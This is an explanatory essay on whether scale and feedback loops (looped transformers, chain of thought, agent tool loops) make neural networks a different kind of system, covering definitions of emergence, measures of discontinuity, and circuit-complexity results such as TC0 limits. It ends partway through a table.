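# Whether Scale and Feedback Loops Turn a Neural Network into a Different Kind of System

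## Neural networks, scale and three kinds of feedback loop

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many copies of a simple unit that adds up numbers and passes on the result. These networks now write software, translate between languages and solve mathematics problems. The largest contain more than a trillion adjustable numbers, while one in a textbook diagram may contain fewer than twenty, but both use much the same unit. Engineers have also found several ways to feed a network's results back into it as input. Does making a network a million times larger and feeding its results back into it turn it into a different kind of system?

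A neural network's size and its use of feedback can vary independently. A trillion-parameter model that gives a one-word answer may run straight from input to output without feedback. By contrast, *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) adds a feedback channel to a two-layer network with about two million parameters.

### Units, parameters and training

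A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. *Neural network models and deep learning* (Kriegeskorte and Golan, 2019), a primer for biologists, describes a network with two input units, three units in a middle layer and two output units. It has twelve weights and five biases, for a total of seventeen parameters.

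The function *f* has to be nonlinear. If every unit passed on only its weighted sum, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With a suitable nonlinear *f*, a single middle layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function to any desired precision. Adding units of the same kind therefore widens the range of functions that even a very simple network can approximate, though the number needed may be impractically large and training may never find the right weights.

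The network in the primer's diagram is a feedforward network, which means signals pass from input to output without returning to an earlier unit. A forward pass is one run of an input through the layers to an output. Depth is the number of layer computations that must run in sequence during that pass.

A language model is a network that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

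Training starts from random parameters and lowers the loss in small steps. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers and computes, for every parameter *w*, how much the loss *L* would change if *w* changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a little way downhill:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the step size. The procedure repeats over many batches of text, which can total trillions of tokens for current models. Nobody writes the rules of grammar or arithmetic into the network. In post-training, developers then adjust the same parameters using examples of good answers and rewards for correct ones.

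Training is a kind of feedback, since it uses errors in the output to adjust the parameters. The loops described below run while the model is in use and do not change the parameters.

### The transformer

Most leading models use the transformer design. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called the hidden state for that position, and passes the hidden states through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention stage, which moves information between positions, and a small feedforward network, which works on each position separately. (Many papers call a whole block a "layer", and a model's layer count is usually its number of blocks.) After the last block, an output stage converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

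Attention consists of several heads running in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each hidden state. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it may use, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. In effect, the head looks up information by content. For example, one head might link a pronoun to its noun, while another links a digit to the digit in the same column of a sum. In models that generate text, a mask blocks all later positions, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

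Within one forward pass, no layer's output returns to an earlier layer. For example, the hidden state from block 10 goes to block 11 and never to block 3.

### Four ways to scale

The word "scale" covers several quantities. The first is the number of parameters, which ranges from millions to over a trillion in the models that the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes. The factor of a million comes from this range. Developers can add parameters by widening layers or by adding more layers, but only adding layers makes a network deeper.

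The second quantity is the amount of training data, and the third is training compute, the total number of calculations used in training. For an ordinary transformer, training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A larger model has therefore usually had more compute, and often more data. If it has an ability that a smaller model lacks, only a comparison that holds the rest fixed can show whether the parameter count alone is responsible.

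The fourth kind of scaling is in compute per answer. A developer can leave a trained model unchanged and let it work longer on each question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Scale and feedback are hard to separate here, because the usual way to use more compute on an answer is to run a loop more times.

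### Three places for a loop

The first place is inside the network. The older form is the recurrent network, whose internal state goes back into the same units at the next step, together with the next piece of input. The newer form is the looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times on each token. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of these models, write the basic version as

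*h*ᵣ₊₁ = *F*_θ(*h*ᵣ)

where *h*ᵣ is the hidden state after *r* rounds, *F* is the shared block and θ stands for its parameters. The hidden state goes back in and changes every round, while θ stays fixed. If the block contains *L* layers and the recurrence count is *R*, the loop has a depth of *R* × *L* with the parameters of only *L* layers.

Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an openly available model that sends each token through 22 transformer blocks and then through the same 22 again. This takes about as much computation as 44 separate blocks but requires storing only half the block parameters. Le and colleagues describe variants of looping, some of which add a few parameters specific to each round and some of which supply the original input again every time. Raschka thinks it highly likely that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also uses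 looping, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

The second loop runs through the model's own text, and ordinary language models already have it. A forward pass yields one token. To write a second, the software appends the first to the input and runs the network again. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop. So a language model that writes more than one token is feedforward within each pass and looped across passes. Chain of thought deliberately uses this loop, with the model writing intermediate reasoning as text and then reading it back as input. The parameters again stay fixed.

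This loop returns little information. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. The hidden state behind it is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Attention can also use stored results from earlier positions, but a result stored at one layer is available only to the layers above it. To go through all the layers again, an intermediate result has to pass through the written token. To widen this channel, Wang and colleagues propose returning the top hidden state along with the token, and Tirosh and colleagues propose returning a truncated version of the model's next-token probabilities. These designs fall between the first loop and the second.

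The third loop runs through the world outside the model. An agent program, which van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, is software that gives a model tools and memory and returns the results of its actions. When a model operates a computer, the program gives it a task and a screenshot, the model outputs a mouse click or keystrokes, and the program carries them out and returns a new screenshot. Raschka describes this cycle as part of training, which then uses a record of successes and failures to adjust the model's parameters. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed, but files, web pages and stored notes can change.

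In the other two loops, the network produces what is fed back, either a hidden state or a written token. A tool can instead return something that the network could not have computed from its input, such as today's weather or the output of another program.

### One sum, followed through

In the sum 58,274,613 + 41,725,389, the last column gives 3 + 9 = 12, which produces a carry. Every other column adds up to 9, so the carry runs through to the left and the answer is 100,000,002. If the final 9 of the second number were a 6, the answer would be 99,999,999. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the last digit of the question, which is awkward for a model that writes from left to right. This example assumes, for simplicity, that each digit is one token.

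**A single forward pass** has to produce that first digit, 1 or 9, without writing out any intermediate steps. Models have some of what this requires. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports individual units in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that track the ones digit and the tens digit of a sum of two numbers below 100. Carries are the weak point. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied two models of about seven billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, on sums of three-digit numbers. They trained simple classifiers to recover the digits of the answer from the hidden states just before the model wrote the first digit. The last digit was mostly unrecoverable, with the classifiers getting it right less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

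The models behaved as if they used only the next column to the right to work out the first digit. That is enough for 147 + 293, where the middle column gives 13 and a carry is certain. In 147 + 255, the middle column gives 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the units column. The researchers calculated that a one-column rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma and somewhat above Mistral's 94.6%. The match is less close than it appears because the calculation treats all nineteen possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up one time in ten, and the same rule would score about 95%. Better evidence comes from their separate problem sets for each carry pattern, where the errors were concentrated in problems whose middle column summed to 9.

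This finding covers only two small models from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't establish a limit on forward passes in general. A network doesn't have to add column by column from the right. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) describes a parallel method that adds all the columns at once and then propagates the carries, though the propagation still has to fit within the network's layers.

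**With a loop inside the network**, the same layers can run repeatedly. If the early layers have collected the eight column sums into one hidden state, and the shared block has learned to move a carry one column to the left, eight rounds complete the addition. A sum with twenty columns would take twenty rounds with the same parameters. This example is idealised, and a trained network may find another procedure or none that works. It still shows why *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of looped transformers on step-by-step tasks, distinguishes the number of steps a problem requires from the number of times the model runs its block.

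**With the loop through text**, each digit of the answer gets its own forward pass. In a model with 32 layers, nine digits make a chain of up to 288 layer computations. These extra passes come too late for a model that writes the answer directly, because the first digit depends on the whole carry chain and must be produced before any output has been fed back. One remedy is to write the answer in reverse, so that each step can work out the carry from the digits just written, as *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) explains.

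The other remedy is for the model to write out its working before the answer. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) gives a short example, 4324 + 139. The first stage records a carry of 1 and the digit 3, and later stages extend the answer to 63, then 463, then 4463. No pass has to add more than one column, because the text holds the carry. A wrong carry also stays in the text, and later passes will build on it unless the model catches the mistake.

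**With the loop through the world**, the model can write one line of code that adds the two numbers. The agent program runs the line and puts the result, 100,000,002, into the model's next input, and the model copies it into its answer. The network has to choose the tool, copy sixteen digits correctly and use the result, while an ordinary processor does the arithmetic, including all the carrying. Whether the ability to add belongs to the network alone or to the network and its tools depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

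## Tests for "the same kind of system" and for an emergent ability

Drawing a system's boundary determines which parts belong to it, but not what makes two systems the same kind. The claim that a large network is just a bigger version of a small one could mean that the two share a design, can compute the same functions, use the same mechanism or follow the same scaling law. These four categories are a working way to sort the evidence. They do not come from the literature, and other divisions are possible.

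### Four meanings of "the same kind"

Two networks have the same design if they have the same kinds of units and layers, connected in the same way, and are trained by the same rule. By this standard, a transformer with ten million parameters and one with a trillion are the same kind of system if they differ only in the number and width of their blocks. Adding a loop changes the design, but the change can be small. Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, runs an ordinary stack of blocks twice.

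Two networks belong to the same class of computable functions if, with suitable parameters, each can compute whatever the other can. The result depends on whether one compares single networks or families. A network with three middle units cannot compute everything that one with three million can, but both belong to the family of networks with one middle layer, however wide that layer is. With loops, the function class can differ even when the parameters are identical. The idealised carry-moving block can add numbers of any length if its recurrence count can grow with the number of columns, but not if the count is fixed at eight.

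Two systems share a mechanism if they go through the same internal causal steps. Column-by-column and parallel addition compute the same function by different mechanisms. Networks of the same design can also differ in mechanism. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, describe unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on double descent, a pattern in which the loss on unseen data falls as a network grows, then rises, then falls again. Guth and Ménard found that the encoding changed at the peak of this curve, although the design stayed the same. Before the change, the variation in the network's weights dropped off exponentially across independent directions, so a few directions carried nearly all of it. Afterwards, it followed a power law, with a long tail of smaller directions that still mattered.

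A scaling law in its simplest form is a power law,

*L* = *a* · *N*⁻ᵅ

where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, and *a* and α are constants that researchers fit to measured models. Every tenfold increase in *N* multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10⁻ᵅ. Two networks are the same kind of system in this sense if one pair of constants fits both. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, draws on measurements by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whose trends ran over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of a break at the upper end. Kaplan and colleagues also found that performance depended strongly on scale and only weakly on shape, such as the balance between depth and width. Networks that allow quite different numbers of sequential steps can therefore share a scaling law, although Havlík expects this to fail at extreme proportions. An unbroken law also leaves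 room for surprises in particular abilities, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and any one task contributes very little to it.

### More of the same, and something new

Scientists usually use the term "emergence" for a change of kind that comes from adding more of the same. The physicist Anderson gave the classic statement of the idea in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same simple laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Each level of complexity has properties that require their own concepts. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before they explained it.

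Anderson's simplest example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip, and the nitrogen can pass through the base to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate. Sugar, with about 40 atoms, never inverts, so its left- or right-handedness is a fixed property. The same laws apply to all these molecules, and fixed handedness doesn't appear at any particular point in the series.

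Anderson also discussed sharp changes, such as phase transitions, but these are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. A real crystal has so many atoms that being finite hardly matters. Neural networks are also finite, so if the analogy with physics holds, their "sharp" transitions can only be steep.

Ten years later Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, brought the idea to neural networks. Hopfield's network is recurrent. Each unit *i* is either on (*V*ᵢ = 1) or off (*V*ᵢ = 0), and at random moments it adds up the signals from the other units through connections of strength *T*ᵢⱼ:

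*V*ᵢ ← 1 if Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ*V*ⱼ > 0, and *V*ᵢ ← 0 if Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ*V*ⱼ < 0

To store a set of patterns, one sets each connection by a formula. Every pattern adds 1 to *T*ᵢⱼ if units *i* and *j* are in the same state in that pattern and subtracts 1 if they are in different states. The connections are then symmetric, and no update can raise the quantity

*E* = −½ Σ *T*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢ*V*ⱼ

The network's energy therefore falls until the network settles, usually in the stored pattern closest to its starting state. Given part of a bibliographic reference, such as one author's name and the year, a network of this type could restore the whole entry, even though no single unit stores it.

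In simulations with 100 units, the network recalled five stored patterns almost perfectly. With fifteen patterns, it recalled about half with few errors and ended in a quite different state for the rest. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. Capacity therefore grows in proportion to the number of units, with no threshold size at which memory appears. The sharp change occurs when a network stores more patterns than its limit, which makes all its memories irretrievable unless it has some way to forget old ones.

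Hopfield credited his paper's interesting results to strong backward connections, which earlier feedforward networks, the Perceptrons, lacked. The paper is an early argument for feedback, but it contains no controlled comparison. The Perceptron studies also differed in their research questions and in how they timed the neurons' updates.

*Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that arises from a quantitative increase in scale, and "phase transition" for the cases in which the change is sharp. The change is sharp in uranium, where a chain reaction requires a critical mass, whereas labour specialises gradually as an economy grows. Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) uses melting ice as its example and notes that emergent behaviour often, though not always, appears quickly at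 some threshold.

Examples from physics support distinguishing a sudden jump from a change of kind. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Water's density jumps when it boils, but liquid water can also become gas without any jump if it passes through higher pressures and temperatures. McKenzie therefore counts the difference between liquid and gas as one of degree. Glasses, by contrast, acquire novel properties through a smooth crossover as they cool. So a jump on a graph of test scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of kind.

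### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers have argued mainly about whether one can deduce the whole from its parts. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the lower-level rules. His example of weak emergence is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid, and although this follows from the rules, few people would guess it from them. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence.

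A language model's outputs follow from its parameters, its input and any random numbers used to pick the next token, so someone with enough time could work them out by arithmetic. An ability such as adding or translating can therefore be emergent only in the weak sense, whatever one thinks about consciousness.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a stricter account of weak emergence. A property of the whole is weakly emergent if it can be derived from complete knowledge of the parts, but only by simulating the system step by step. Bedau's later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, contrasts this with "nominal" emergence, which requires only that the whole have a kind of property that its parts cannot have. A circle's shape is nominally emergent because the points that make up the circle have no shape. But anyone who knows that all the points lie at the same distance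 from a centre can derive the shape at once, without a simulation.

Applying Bedau's definition to a neural network means asking whether any short cut can predict what the network will be able to do. A scaling law is a rough short cut, since it forecasts a large model's loss before anyone trains the model, though it extrapolates from smaller models and derives nothing from the network's units. If no comparable formula forecasts a particular ability, developers have to train the model to find out whether it has that ability. Havlík suggests that network abilities are weakly emergent in about this way. But Bedau's definition requires that no short cut exist, and experiments can show only that nobody has found one yet.

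Bedau meant weak emergence to be a fact about the system, but *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson (2013) that it is a fact about what people can know. Chalmers had accepted something similar, writing that emergence depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. On that view, an ability could stop being emergent when forecasting methods improve, even if the network doesn't change.

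### Definitions for language models

Most papers on language models start from the definition of emergence by Wei and colleagues (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they add that one "thus" cannot predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. That conclusion does not follow, because an ability may be absent from every small model while some finer measurement shows steady progress towards it. The later dispute over metrics centers on this possibility.

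Havlík lists several rival definitions of emergence. Some researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Since pretraining explicitly rewards only text prediction, nearly everything else a model learns during pretraining would count. Du and colleagues use loss instead of size, calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This allows comparisons between models of different sizes that predict text equally well, but this definition, too, is based only on outward performance.

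Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network. They start from the way physicists treat a fluid. Tracking every molecule is hopeless, but a few bulk quantities such as pressure and density are enough to predict the flow, and once one has them the molecular details no longer help. The bulk quantities are a coarse-graining, a short description that stands in for a long one. For a language model, they would reserve "emergence" for cases in which successful performance goes together with a new coarse-grained representation inside the network. They list five signs, of which at least some should be present:

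- a new internal organisation that arises as the number of generic components grows
- a rapid change to a new organisation, as in a phase transition
- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- new basic elements in which the system encodes regularities
- the use of what it learned on one task to solve different ones

A jump in scores is not enough on this account. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last control loop, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call the result emergent. Krakauer and colleagues see a related problem with anything that learns. In a crystal, complex structure comes out of simple parts with simple interactions. Training, by contrast, adjusts every weight individually to fit an enormous body of human text, so much of the complexity may have been in the text to begin with. (Chalmers made a similar contrast between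 a neural network and a program in COBOL, a language for business software, whose complexity comes from its programmers. He put neural networks on the emergent side, but in notes from 1990, long before networks trained on this scale.)

Krakauer and colleagues leave open the possibility that learned systems can show emergence. One of their candidates is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its hidden states, although nobody had given it one. The definition by Wei and colleagues does not cover this case because it involved no increase in scale. The evidence is also incomplete by the stricter standard. One later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, which is hardly a compact model. Krakauer and colleagues also think there is only weak evidence that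 the network uses the representation to choose its moves.

They also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator is capable, but it cannot turn its method for one problem into a method for another. They use "intelligence" to mean doing "more with less", which is solving a wide range of problems with little effort and a few reusable concepts, often by analogy. They find emergent intelligence in human reasoning and consider it unproven in language models. Because the criterion concerns how efficiently a system solves problems, better test results cannot show that a model meets it without evidence of how the model reached them.

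Havlík's own position is much broader. He objects that Wei and colleagues look only at outward performance. If developers had only ever built large models, he argues, nobody could show that small models lacked an ability, yet the ability would still exist and have the same causes. Havlík counts an ability as emergent if it belongs to the network as a whole and to none of its units, as recognising cats does. He concludes that the abilities networks acquire in training are emergent.

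If so, every learned ability is emergent, including whatever a network with seventeen parameters learns. Chalmers had dismissed such a definition because filing cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that their parts lack, and Bedau's example of a circle illustrates the same problem. Havlík can reply that he means Bedau's stricter notion, on which nobody can work out what a network will learn without training it. But that excludes few networks, since even for a tiny nonlinear network there is usually no formula for where gradient descent will end up. The thought experiment is a fair criticism of a definition that depends on which models happen to exist, but a term that applies to both the smallest and the largest networks cannot distinguish them.

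### How large is a jump?

Words like "sudden" need a number. One comes from a research group that studied the history of technology, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets it out. The group measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress a single step contains:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit step equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departs from it. At least two earlier points are needed to establish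 a trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applied the measure to 38 trends and found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of them. The group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share among all trends is probably lower. Neither of the two AI cases showed a jump of more than ten years. One was AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, judged against the contest's two previous years. The other was the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018.

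The result can depend heavily on the assumed trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, at a rate that itself kept rising. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* similarly notes that the industrial revolution can be seen as a break in the growth of the world economy or as part of a single accelerating curve that is "continuous, but fast".

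The same calculation works with model size in place of time. If models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters solve 1%, 8% and 64% of the problems in a test, the first step sets a straight-line trend of 7 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. The second step added 56 points, which would take eight tenfold increases on that trend. It took only one, so the discontinuity is the other seven. On an exponential trend, each tenfold increase multiplies the score by eight, and the discontinuity is zero. Three models are too few to show which trend is right.

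The measure also fails when an ability is entirely new. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that any increase from zero counts as infinitely many years of progress in one step. For an ability that seems to come from nowhere, the measure is useful only if a finer score was already above zero.

### Five requirements

The definitions and the objections to them suggest five requirements for a claim that scale or feedback has produced an emergent ability.

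One test for an emergent ability is whether it is absent at small scale. Several smaller models of the same design must do no better than guessing. For a claim about feedback, the comparison is with the same network with the loop switched off.

The finding also has to be robust to the choice of metric, the number of test problems and the random seed. If a model gets each digit of a nine-digit answer right half the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole answer right only 0.2% of the time. At 90% per digit the figure is 39%, and at 99% it is 91%. Steady improvement per digit can therefore look like a sudden jump when only whole answers are scored. The number of problems matters because a model that solves 1% of problems has a 37% chance of solving none in a test of 100, and will then appear to lack the ability. The seed matters too. Havlík cites a finding by Summers and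 Dinneen (2021) that changing one initial weight by about one part in ten billion can alter the outcome of training as much as choosing all the initial weights afresh. If only one small model and one large model are tested, the difference between their results may be partly due to chance.

An ability counts as unpredictable only if forecasts fail even when they use finer measurements, such as the accuracy of each step or the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the smaller models all score zero, failure to extrapolate from those scores shows very little. The forecast should also come before the large model's result is known, because it is easy to find a curve that fits afterwards.

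To show that the network now works differently, researchers have to find a new internal representation, show that smaller or earlier versions lack it, and alter it to check that the behaviour changes accordingly. The OthelloGPT case was missing causal evidence of the kind this last step provides.

Finally, the cause has to be scale or feedback, not the data or the test setup. Besides more training text, a larger model may have had more post-training or better prompts. Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the use of examples in the prompt. Havlík replies that inputs are an integral part of how a network works, so a prompt cannot be a rival explanation to the network itself. That may be right about where the ability resides, but if the large model received worked examples and the small one did not, nobody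 can tell how much of the difference between them is due to size.

Robustness matters under every definition of "emergent", because a faulty measurement undermines any claim about an ability. Whether the other four requirements apply depends on the definition.

| Definition | Absence at small scale | Failure of forecasts | Identified internal change | Attribution to scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt: qualitative change from an increase in quantity | Yes | No | No | Yes |
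| Wei and colleagues: absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable from the smaller | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bedau: derivable only by simulation | No | Yes, for every possible short cut | No | No |
| Krakauer and colleagues: performance with a new coarse-grained representation | Only for claims about scale | No | Yes | Only for claims about scale |
| Havlík: a learned ability of the whole network | No | No | No | No |

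A phase transition in Steinhardt's sense also requires a measured discontinuity. Forecasts need not have missed it, since a sharp change can be entirely predictable, as when ice melts at a known temperature.

Steinhardt defined emergence in terms of scale, as did Wei and colleagues. Neither definition covers an ability that appears when someone adds a loop to a network of fixed size, unless the extra computation counts as scale. Hopfield, however, had used "emergent" for a network whose abilities he credited to its feedback.

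## What feedback adds to what a network can compute

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, offers a controlled comparison that Hopfield's paper lacked. Researchers can use it to study whether a network with a loop can solve problems that the same network without the loop could not solve with any parameters.

### Circuits of fixed depth

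This comparison is usually made with Boolean circuits. A circuit's inputs are bits, and wires connect its gates without forming any loop. AND, OR and NOT gates work as in ordinary logic, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A majority gate is nearly identical to a neural network unit with equal weights and a function *f* that jumps from 0 to 1, so a circuit of majority gates is a simple feedforward network.

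One circuit handles inputs of only one length. Theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length *n*, and ask how size and depth grow with *n*. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that a family can solve if

- its depth is the same for every *n*
- its size is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³
- its AND, OR and majority gates can each take any number of inputs.

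A single simple procedure must also be able to produce the circuit for any input length *n*. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) explains that without this condition, a family of circuits could solve a version of the halting problem, which no computer can solve, because each circuit could have the right answer for its input length built in.

Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC⁰, which provably cannot compute a majority. It can still add two numbers of any length. A column receives a carry if some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and a circuit can check this for all the columns at once. So in principle, a sum like 58,274,613 + 41,725,389 does not need a loop.

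### Why one forward pass stays in TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass of a transformer can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can. The theorem assumes that the number of layers and attention heads stays fixed as the input grows, that the text has polynomial length, and that each number inside the network has at most about log *n* bits of precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this result and those that followed it.

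The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. A circuit of fixed depth can multiply and add a few short numbers. Attention is harder because a head may have to average *n* values, but majority gates can add *n* short numbers in a depth that does not grow with *n*. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and so does a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

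Assuming log *n* bits of precision is a compromise between constant and unlimited precision. It takes that many bits to give each of *n* positions its own label, or about 18 bits for a text of 256,000 tokens. With a constant number of bits, a head cannot spread its attention evenly over a long text, and a single pass can compute only functions in AC⁰. With unlimited precision the network could do much more, but no real computer has that.

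Svete and colleagues show that a transformer with logarithmic precision stays within TC⁰ whether its width is constant or grows as a power of *n*. Adding layers does not change this if their number is fixed in advance. In a single pass, a transformer with ten million parameters and one with a trillion are both confined to TC⁰, though they may differ greatly in which TC⁰ problems they can solve and how long the inputs can be.

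Networks without feedback could also compute functions outside TC⁰ if their number of layers grew with the length of the input, because the limit depends on the number of sequential steps. But each deeper network would need its own, larger set of parameters, whereas a loop can reuse one set for as many steps as the input requires.

### Composing a thousand permutations

Showing why growing depth might matter requires a task that is harder to do in parallel than addition. The standard example is combining permutations, which are rules for rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. Given a list of 1,024 of these, the task is to find the single permutation that has the same effect as applying them all in order.

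The order of rearrangements matters. Swapping the first two objects in ABCDE gives BACDE, and then moving the last object to the front gives EBACD. Doing these steps in the opposite order gives AEBCD.

The obvious way to compose the 1,024 permutations is to go through the list in order, keeping track of the result so far, which takes 1,023 sequential steps. But one can also combine neighbours in pairs, because grouping doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same. The first round leaves 512 permutations, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. This still takes 1,023 compositions in total, but all those in the same round can happen at once. Doubling the length of the list adds 1,024 steps to the sequential method but only one round to the pairwise method.

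Combining larger groups would take fewer rounds but require a much larger lookup table. The table needs 120² = 14,400 entries for pairs; about 207 million for groups of four, which need only five rounds; and more than 10⁶⁶ for groups of 32, which need only two. If the number of rounds stays fixed while the list grows, the groups must grow too, and the table soon outgrows any fixed power of *n*.

This rules out only lookup tables, and a cleverer method could exist. If order did not matter, a circuit could count how often each permutation appears and work out the result from the totals. The permutations of up to four objects can be broken into stages in which order does not matter, but those of five objects cannot. Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in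 a depth proportional to log *n*. TC⁰ lies inside NC¹, so if a TC⁰ family could compose these permutations for lists of every length, the two classes would be identical. Most complexity theorists believe they differ.

### What each loop changes

The loop through text lets the model work through the list of permutations one at a time. The model writes down the result so far, so each pass only has to look up that result and the next permutation.

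Merrill and Sabharwal also proved the general theorem that a transformer with a polynomially long chain of thought can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one cell at a time. The transformer has no tape, so each token it writes records the machine's new state, the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol the machine reads next, the network adds up all the past moves to get the current position, finds the last time the machine was there and looks up what it wrote, all in one forward pass.

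Kolaitis and Sengupta also list what shorter chains can do. A chain whose length is proportional to *n* is enough for any problem that a computer can solve in linear time. A chain of only about log *n* tokens adds nothing, and the model stays in TC⁰, because there are so few possible chains of that length. Ten tokens drawn from two symbols, for example, can form only 1,024 chains. A circuit can check all the possible chains in parallel, find the one the model would write, and read off the answer.

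Padding a transformer's input with filler tokens, such as dots, gives it more positions to compute in but no more steps, because the filler tokens don't return any result to the first layer. Svete and colleagues prove that a transformer with fixed depth and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Without padding, the work attention does grows only as the square of the input length. Padding removes that limit and lets the network use all of TC⁰, but doesn't take it beyond that class.

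The loop inside the network allows the pairwise method. In an idealised looped transformer, each run of the shared block carries out one round, so a list of 1,024 permutations takes ten runs and a list of 2,048 takes eleven, with the same parameters. More generally, Svete and colleagues prove that a looped transformer with polynomial padding and a recurrence count that grows as (log *n*)ᵈ can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class solvable by circuits with the same gates and a depth of that order. Together, these classes make up NC, the problems that a parallel computer can solve very quickly. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) cites the result that a depth proportional to log *n* is enough to decide whether two points in a graph are connected, while under standard conjectures a fixed depth is not.

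| Transformer with logarithmic precision and a fixed set of layers | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| One forward pass | Problems within TC⁰ |
| One pass with polynomial padding | Exactly TC⁰ |
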